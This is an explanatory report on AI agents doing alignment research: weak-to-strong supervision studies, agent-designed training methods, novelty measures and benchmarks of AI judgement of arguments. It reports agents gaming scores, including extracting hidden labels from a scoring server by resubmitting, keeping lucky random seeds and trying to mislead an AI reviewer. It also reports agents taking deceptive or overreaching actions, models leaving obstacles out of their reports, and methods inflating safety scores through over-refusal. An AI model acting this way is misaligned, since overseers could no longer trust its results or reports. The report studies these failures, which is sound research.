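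An agent may also mistake a familiar method for an original one. According to *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Code repeatedly treated cosine learning-rate schedules, a standard way to adjust how fast a model learns, as a creative breakthrough. Telling an agent to avoid familiar methods does little if it doesn't recognise them as familiar.

Another approach is to measure how much of a hint a model needs. In *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026), a model tries to work out the idea of a paper it hasn't seen by writing multiple-choice questions. It gives each possible answer a probability *p*, and a second model that has the paper chooses the answer. The chosen answer counts as a hint of −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer that the first model gave a one-in-eight chance counts as three bits.

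For 87 papers from May to September 2026, Fable 5.1 needed a median of about 70 bits of hints to reach the central idea, roughly the information in 15 random letters. The model's chance of reaching such an idea with no hints is therefore at least 2⁻⁷⁰, which is tiny. But this is the chance of producing one particular idea, which a person would also need hints to guess. Wen and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean models can't produce good ideas by themselves.

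When Claude Opus 5 succeeded, it needed 72 bits of hints on average, and about 44 of those were for keywords naming concepts missing from its draft. These concepts were usually not among its first guesses. So the model often needed part of the idea itself, and pushing it away from the usual methods would probably not have been enough.

However, at least some of this limitation isn't fixed, because training can reduce how much help a model needs. On an easier version of the test, with 40 papers, GLM-5.3 needed 53 bits of hints, while GLM-5.2 had needed 101. Both began as the same base model, so the difference came from later training.

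Habit probably explains much of why the agents explored a narrow range of ideas, because assigning them topics easily widened it. The unusual ideas usually did badly, which habit doesn't explain. The agents seem to have trouble telling which new ideas are worth pursuing and making those ideas work.

A cleaner test would use problems on which every known method fails but people have found a new, unpublished one that works. Some agents would get ordinary instructions, some a list of banned methods, and some a hint that doesn't name the missing concept. (Anthropic has already tried forcing novelty on its own alignment agents.) Human experts who hadn't seen the solution would work under the same conditions. If the agents succeeded with only the ban or the hint, habit would better explain why they usually stick to known methods. If they still had to be told the concept when the experts didn't,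 the problem would be that they couldn't find it themselves.

This test would work only for methods, because no score could show whether a new alignment concept had succeeded.

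## What happened when AI agents did alignment research against a score?

Anthropic has run two studies in which its automated alignment researchers (AARs) could see a score for their work. In April 2026 these agents worked on a single open problem, and in August on ten kinds of misbehaviour that people already knew how to measure. The agents beat human researchers both times, although neither comparison was on equal terms.

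### Learning from a worse teacher

The April problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman models. The researchers hoped that the strong model would already know how to do the task, so the weaker model would only have to bring that knowledge out. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. Encouraging GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%.

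According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), later research kept the same procedure and measure, performance gap recovered (PGR). If a weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. These accuracies are invented, but the PGRs are real: people scored 0.23 and agents scored 0.97 in the April study.

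### Nine agents and five days

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The student model had four billion parameters and the teacher had half a billion. The two models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The correct labels stayed on the server. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and left the rest to the agents.

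Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two researchers were adjusting existing methods, though, while the agents could change the methods and start from the researchers' code. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days also put in only 112 hours. The agents could request a score as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by the same test that produced the 0.97, which must have inflated it somewhat.

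A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents hadn't used. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The code score is still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. It relied on the student's guesses before any training, which were much poorer for code.

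The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. The technical post identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't tell us how the 0.97 method would have done. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported the trial as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method tested the agents' most effective one. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. This one failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't scale, but the study hasn't yet produced any evidence that they do.

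### A method its readers called alien

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' methods intuitive but described a few as "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which decides which of the teacher's labels the student should learn from:

1. Run each training example through the strong model and record its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the example inside the model.
2. Check whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding, and whether examples with similar embeddings have the same label. If so, the label fits the way the strong model already organises the examples.
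3. Favour examples with many close neighbours, and examples on which the teacher was only moderately sure. (A very confident label may come from a shortcut and a very unsure one may be noise.)
4. Combine the four scores, keep the top half of the examples and train the student on those.

This method had a PGR of 0.75. None of its steps is hard to follow, and the concept wasn't new. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already used "overlap density" to explain why a student can outdo its teacher. In this account, some examples contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard pattern that only the student can use. The teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The student can then correctly label examples that contain only the hard pattern, which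 the teacher often gets wrong.

Shin and colleagues also built an algorithm to find the overlapping examples. It picks the examples on which the teacher has little confidence, then searches the rest for similar ones. The agent's method has the same name and much the same aim but calculates its scores differently. On this report's scale of novelty, it is at most a new method inside a known framework.

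The agents' Epiplexity method is similar in this respect. Its name comes from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which appeared three months before the study and defines epiplexity as the structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The agent estimated this for each example from how far the model's error fell during training, and trusted the label less when the error hardly fell. Turning recent theory into a working method is useful research, but people had supplied the concept.

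Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify, a prospect Anthropic calls "alien science". So far the researchers have spent much less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. That supports the claim by Leike, who co-wrote the study, that evaluation is easier than generation, at least where a score provides much of the evaluation. But the Overlap Density case is a reason to be careful with the word "alien", because a method can look strange to reviewers who don't know the paper it resembles. Reviewers of AI-written proposals missed copied ideas for the same reason.

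### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the maths data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it every time. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which AI model had written each program and which models' programs were more often correct.

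Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by submitting their predictions, changing one answer and submitting them again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. They did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. Others trained the same method many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.

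Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours.

A common safeguard also failed. Researchers often keep back some test data that differs from the training data, assuming that a shortcut won't work there. The maths and code tests included harder problems for this purpose, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

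### Ten failures that people could already measure

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and falling for jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into complying with harmful requests). For each failure, four agents surveyed the published literature. Five more then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per method.

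Before each trial, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't alter once it saw the result. Another AI read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took its training answers from a more capable model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and a method's score on each was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

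The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores ∛(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.2, or 20%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, it scores zero, so an agent can't do well by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten failures, the top method also did better than the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the response. The researchers had not used Petri to pick these methods, so this is better evidence of a real change in behaviour than anything in the April study. The improvements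 varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, while the best for sycophancy closed only 26%.

Cheating seems to have been less common. The researchers' monitor caught it in 39 of the 1,601 cases, though it may have missed others. In most of the 39, agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight, they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 led to a method that the study reports as a success.

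### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

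The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while an agent that scored zero could change something and try again. That matters a great deal when failing to improve one benchmark reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea, so their early attempts evidently weren't better than it. Most of the agents' advantage probably came from being able to experiment.

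Each agent result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still tend to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They see it as a reason to divide the labour, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour.

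The improvements also came with lower scores for following instructions, which fell in all ten reported runs and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the ability check because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. According to the study, passing this check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that the model is as capable as before.

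### Training a stronger successor

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the agents themselves. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had had some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could write training data but not invent training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures without making any of them significantly worse.

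It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published training recipes for open models use hundreds of times as many.

This is probably the most practically important result in either study, because it resembles what developers would want from automated alignment research. But the agent was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. That audit covers only ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. The researchers also haven't tested whether such gains survive long training on other tasks, when new misbehaviour might appear.

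### The agents mostly followed the literature

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a paper from 2023. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly with a standard technique from the same year. An appendix to the earlier version of the study on Anthropic's blog calls each failure a "method monoculture".

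In the deception results, for example, the best human idea and the best agent idea both involved training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true claim and the other a false one. This taught the model to correct false claims without contradicting everything it was told. Each idea was a sensible refinement of a published approach.

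The agents may have converged partly because the researchers had them all read the same literature survey and let them see which methods were ahead. The agents did change course on two failures, switching to a different kind of training once it did better. Across the ten failures, how widely the agents explored didn't correlate with how much they improved their scores.

In April, though, variety did seem to help. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

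*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of ideas in family *i*. *H* is 0 bits if all the ideas belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. When nine agents started without assigned directions, the entropy of their ideas fell quickly as they settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. Their final PGR was almost triple the human 0.23, but well short of the 0.97 that agents reached when assigned different directions.

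The August study found no such benefit. Thirty runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. On jailbreaks, the entropy was initially 1.9 bits when five agents were given five different human ideas, compared with 1.5 bits when they shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and entropy later fell to about 0.4 bits regardless of the starting ideas.

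The studies may disagree because their problems differed, or because agents that shared a good literature survey needed less direction. The April result also rests on only one team of agents with directions and one without, whereas the jailbreak experiment repeated each arrangement seven times. The evidence that agents narrow their search by default seems stronger than the evidence that people can reliably fix this by assigning starting points.

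### Forcing the agents to be original

Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only unusual ideas. In one run on sycophancy and one on power seeking, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the literature and rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100. Agents could test only proposals that scored above 60, but they could resubmit without limit.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, ordinary run | 39 | 42 |
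| Novelty of the winning method, filtered run | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Petri audit with the filter | Worse | Much safer |

By this measure, the agents' unfiltered ideas were about as novel as the human ones, and the filter made them considerably more novel without lowering their benchmark scores. So the agents were conventional partly out of habit, since they could produce less obvious methods that worked, at least on the benchmarks, when the conventional ones weren't allowed.

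The audit results are harder to interpret. The novel method against power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method against sycophancy was barely better than no training, even though it had won on the benchmarks. Either result could be luck, since there was only one run for each failure. Still, an unusual method can do well on the tests people wrote without fixing the behaviour they had in mind.

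The filter also relied on an AI to judge novelty, and AI judges often disagree with experts about what is novel. An agent with unlimited resubmissions might learn to make an ordinary method sound surprising. Even if the scores are accurate, a score in the 60s means a combination or component that most researchers wouldn't think of. A new mechanism would score above 80 on the study's scale, and both winners scored well below that.

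### Does the bottleneck move to designing evaluations?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can improve whatever people measure, the hard part is measuring the right thing. Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste.

Some of the August experiments strongly support this. In one, the agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each working against a different benchmark meant to measure the same problem.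 Almost none of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks. The researchers say it is hard to predict which benchmark will produce a general improvement.

An evaluation can also reward the wrong behaviour. In week-long runs on two larger models, the agents got their highest safety scores by making the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one model the top score was 48, compared with 22 for the best method that didn't make the model refuse too much. The researchers had expected this and had a rule to reject such methods, which made the models look safer but left them less useful.

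Even several benchmarks together may stop being informative at some point. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking and put them through the Petri audit, where lower scores are safer:

| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
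| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The agents spent many hours getting from a middling method for deception to the top-ranked one, which was no safer. Eight methods are too few to tell whether the benchmarks had stopped being a useful guide to further improvement or the small models were already about as safe as they could get.

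The claim goes too far if it means finding methods is no longer a problem. The researchers had checked the sycophancy benchmarks and were satisfied with them, but after two days of searching the agents had closed only 26% of the gap. On the larger of the two bigger models, the winning method appeared with 80 hours left, and the next 112 submissions didn't beat it. Larger budgets might have helped, since most methods had only half an hour of training. But if evaluation were the only bottleneck, good benchmarks should have led to bigger improvements.

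Evaluation is also hard to treat as a separate stage, because designing a good measure for a new worry is itself conceptual research. If the bottleneck is moving to evaluation, it is moving towards the ideas with no precedent. Neither study asked the agents to design such a measure. People chose weak-to-strong supervision and PGR in one study, and the ten failures, their benchmarks and the rules against cheating in the other. For each August benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the behaviour they cared about. According to the earlier version of the study, an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked. The later version uses the term "pre-specified" benchmarks, which is more accurate because people, who are fallible, specified them.

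Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation of AI's failures from those of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. Both seem worth trying, partly because people could check the results. But the model would work only if new failures resemble old ones, and the tool would help only after someone has noticed a failure.

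Researchers also have to judge what a high score on a stand-in task implies about alignment, and Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. PGR is a good example because it is measured with a small model in place of a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this setup differs from humans supervising a superhuman model in at least two ways. A future model will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it may copy its supervisor's errors more readily than today's student models do. Today's students have also read a great deal of human writing that contains the right answers, whereas a superhuman model's best knowledge may be harder to draw out because no human ever wrote it down.

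The second difference matters for the April results because several of the agents' methods draw on what the student already knows, and one of them failed on code, where the student knew less. Agents could raise PGR from 0.97 to 1 without making it clearer whether the same methods would work for a human teaching a superhuman model. Someone would have to devise a better stand-in for that situation and persuade other people that it was better.

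## How good is AI judgement where no experiment or proof can settle the matter?

Anyone who proposes a better measure for alignment has to convince other researchers by argument that it measures the right thing. AI could help judge such arguments, and the plans for automated alignment research assume that it eventually will. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), the most direct measurement so far of how well models judge these arguments.

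### Marking arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) set out to measure "conceptual reasoning", the kind of thinking that conceptual research depends on, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They grade how well a model judges arguments, because nobody can mark its answer right or wrong on a question like whether people have free will.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why this is easier. People have long disagreed about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good. But suppose someone defends it only for cases where the amount of good at stake is finite, and a critic objects that it fails when the amount is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant.

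The index combines three tests:

| Test | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments that experts have also rated | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be consistent | 567 consistency rules | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

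According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts don't fully agree.

ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions fit together. Suppose a model puts the chance that a test would catch a scheming model at 30%. Another copy of the same model puts the chance that the test would catch it *and* the company would delay the release at 40%. At least one answer must be wrong, because for any two claims:

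P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

DTBench covers situations in which somebody can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller prize beside it. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it expected you to leave the smaller prize. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take both. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 130 questions about attitudes to such problems but excludes them from the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

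The three scores combine as follows:

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

The estimated ceilings give a maximum score of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1 points. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. These results date from 10 August 2026, so they don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The index total makes models look closer to expert judgement than they may be. Part of it comes from DTBench, whose questions have known answers. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Guessing would get 40%, so Fable 5 scores about 97 out of 100 on a scale where guessing scores zero, which adds 19 points to its index total. ACCoRD also has an objective standard because it measures only whether answers are consistent, and a model could be consistently wrong. LMCA is the only part that tests judgement of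 arguments, and Cooper and colleagues say the best models are still well below its ceiling.

### A bad objection that a model praised

An example from the 2025 paper shows the kind of mistake that LMCA is meant to detect. Many philosophers accept that statements about how things are can't, by themselves, establish how things ought to be. One position in the dataset claims to have found an exception:

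1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A moral conclusion follows from the first two lines, even though they look like ordinary facts, one about what a person believes and one about how reliable she is.

One critique in the dataset is that line 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Line 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so it could be true even if Bertie had no obligations.

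Claude Opus 4 rated the same critique 0.9. The critique fails because line 1 describes a belief. The model included this fact about line 1 in its written reasoning, but still wrote that the line "smuggles in" a moral claim and called this "a well-known fallacy".

A better critique is aimed at line 2, which says that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. This looks like a claim about her reliability, but it is a moral claim, because it implies that whenever she believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

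Both critiques are clear and confident, and both accuse the argument of hiding an "ought" in a premise. A reader judging by style would have little reason to prefer either. Alignment researchers have to distinguish between similar things, such as what a model believes and what a person would conclude.

Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures, but not all.

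### How much closer are experts to one another?

The tables in the 2025 paper describe an earlier dataset of 951 critiques, and the models in them are from 2025 or before. The tables are still useful because they show how experts compared with models on the same arguments.

In one comparison, the group looked at pairs of critiques of the same position. A model got no penalty if it ranked the pair in the same order as the expert. If it reversed the order, its penalty was the difference between the expert's two ratings:

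penalty = expert's higher rating − expert's lower rating

So a model that ranked the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument above the good one would get a penalty of 1, while one that reversed two critiques the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 would get only 0.02. Random ranking produced an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model at the time, got 0.080.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4's average penalty from 0.099 to 0.094 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes could be due to chance. The group's best guess was that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If that is still true, practice on checkable problems won't fully make up for the lack of checkable answers in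 alignment.

The group also measured how far other people's ratings were from those of Emery Cooper, the main rater. Zero would mean identical ratings:

| Rater | Critiques rated by both | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

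GPT-5's judgements were between 28% and 50% further from Cooper's than those of Cooper's colleagues were. GPT-5 did much better than guessing, but another expert would have given a better second opinion.

These people work together, so part of their agreement may come from a shared outlook. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the current version, and most of the scores include no second person's opinion. A philosopher from another tradition might rate some of the arguments quite differently. If so, a model could lose points for disagreeing with Cooper when the model was right.

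The group tested how far the ratings depended on the rater. Between four and six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, people largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

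A few disagreements remained. One involved a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose government had removed their legs at birth, and suggested that they are equally unfree to walk. The four ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, mostly because the raters differed in how intuitive they found the comparison. New alignment concepts will often depend on similar intuitions, for instance about what should count as deception.

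### What a high score would leave open

A model could do well on LMCA without understanding the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the AI-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong. A model could therefore have guessed ratings well by recognising the writer. That shortcut would be useless in automated alignment research, where AI would write most of the arguments, good and bad.

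The topics are also familiar. In the 2025 version, roughly 60% of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs or online forums, so a model may have read replies to them, or at least to very similar positions, whereas an alignment concept with no precedent has no published replies.

The test is also limited because it supplies the objection, and the model only has to rate it. Somebody reviewing a new concept has to think of the objection first, and the most serious flaw may be one that nobody has mentioned. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of this ability. They have one model write a new argument against a position, then show another model existing arguments with their expert ratings and ask it to rate the new one. They report that this produces fairly accurate ratings. Even that would test the ability to criticise somebody else's idea, which is different from coming up with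 the idea.

A model's ratings can also correlate highly with experts' ratings while being far too generous. Suppose a model gives every argument 0.5 plus half of the experts' rating. Its correlation with the experts is perfect, so it scores 100, but it gives a worthless argument 0.5 and a middling one 0.75. A benchmark can reasonably ignore this, since being too generous is a different fault from being unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. But an alignment team deciding whether to act on an argument needs to know how good it is, as well as whether it is better than another.

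### A judge that accepts too much

A study of a very old philosophical method found that generosity was a real problem. Philosophers using this method propose a definition, find a counterexample and repair the definition, and they can repeat these steps for as long as they like. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what you owe. Socrates responds by asking about a friend who lends you weapons while sane and demands them back after going mad.

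In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions of 20 concepts, including "friend", "game", "expert" and "to lie". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote the simple starting definitions, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

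Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics then judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60%. The human raters disagreed with Opus in 108 of their 300 individual judgements, and in 96 of those they rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. So when Opus accepted a counterexample, a given human rater rejected it slightly more than half the time.

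Some counterexamples convinced everyone. Against the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", a model described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. In another case, the counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this isn't a game. Opus accepted it, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists call it one. (The LMCA rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority, which would be a sensible rule for AI reviewers too.)

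Opus was also judging its own work, since it had written the counterexamples. Epoch's staff found that Opus similarly favored its own output on research tasks. The counterexample study can't show whether Opus would have been as generous to a person or another model.

If a judge is simply too generous, a team can correct for that fairly easily by setting a higher threshold. The judge's ability to tell better counterexamples from worse ones matters more, and Opus did this reasonably well. It agreed with the majority of the raters on 68% of the items, while two raters agreed with each other on 57% to 78%, depending on the pair. Opus and the raters also tended to find the same counterexamples important.

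The repairs are more worrying. Drucker and Mahowald ran longer chains of 50 rounds in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. Opus 4.5 rated the results:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness (1–5) | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

The definitions became slightly more accurate over the first two rounds and then stopped improving. After that, the models mostly responded to counterexamples by adding exceptions, and many of the counterexamples were invalid. Letting the models see everything earlier in the chain didn't help.

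The fall in valid counterexamples can't be mainly due to better definitions leaving fewer to find, because the definitions had stopped becoming more accurate long before the end. The instructions also asked for a counterexample in every round, so the models had little opportunity to report finding none.

The comparison with people is incomplete because Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask philosophers to play 50 rounds, and the philosophers might well have got stuck too. Some of the words may have no exact definition. Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Two of the three models in the long chains were also weak by the standards of 2026, but the stronger Opus 4.5 had the same difficulty when it played alone. It judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only between 17% and 30% of those from the sixth to tenth rounds.

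Alignment researchers use the same method when they try to define honesty or power seeking. If one AI repeatedly criticises a definition and another repairs it, the result might soon be long and have so many exceptions that nobody can apply it. The agents that spent six days on an open question did something similar, answering their AI reviewers mainly by adding caveats. Sometimes it is better to abandon a definition when someone finds a good counterexample, and neither study gives much evidence that models do this when they should.

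### Does AI do worse wherever answers are hard to check?

In May 2026, the evaluation group METR found that AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgement than at work where progress was easy to verify. When progress was easy to verify, such as in rebuilding an existing program or making code run faster, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks (*Progress Report*, 2026).

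METR's finding has at least two possible explanations. Developers can train models much more on tasks that a computer can grade, and an agent that can check its progress can discard whatever fails. The finding doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the tasks that needed judgement may also have been harder in other ways.

OpenAI's figures from November show that the pattern isn't universal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its agents finished tasks without human help between 1 August and 18 October. The estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. People can test whether that code works and how fast it runs, so the low figure must have some other cause, such as the size and complexity of the existing software.

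Agents also did worse on longer tasks. In October, they finished 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, 11 percentage points lower than their rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. Both rates had at least doubled since March, but OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for agents.

A human researcher had already judged those tasks worth doing. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Interviews are weak evidence of how common a fault is, but these people use the agents every day.

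How soon a mistake is found may matter more than how often mistakes occur. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument that the others depended on, and it revised fourteen more. The AI had made a serious mistake in a subject where it is exceptionally strong, and somebody found it within a day. If the manuscripts had been about what counts as scheming, there would have been no calculation to check, and work based on the mistake might have continued for years.

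### Leaving out what went wrong

A reader who can't check an argument has to rely partly on the AI's account of its own work, which is not always accurate. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

A milder version of this is to leave something out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

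That is encouraging, because a model that can mention the obstacle when told to must have had some record of it. The same instruction might work for an unanswered objection that the model had noticed but left out. It wouldn't help if the model had considered the objection and wrongly dismissed it, as Opus 4 dismissed the fact that line 1 only reports a belief. The model could then honestly write that it had found no serious problems.

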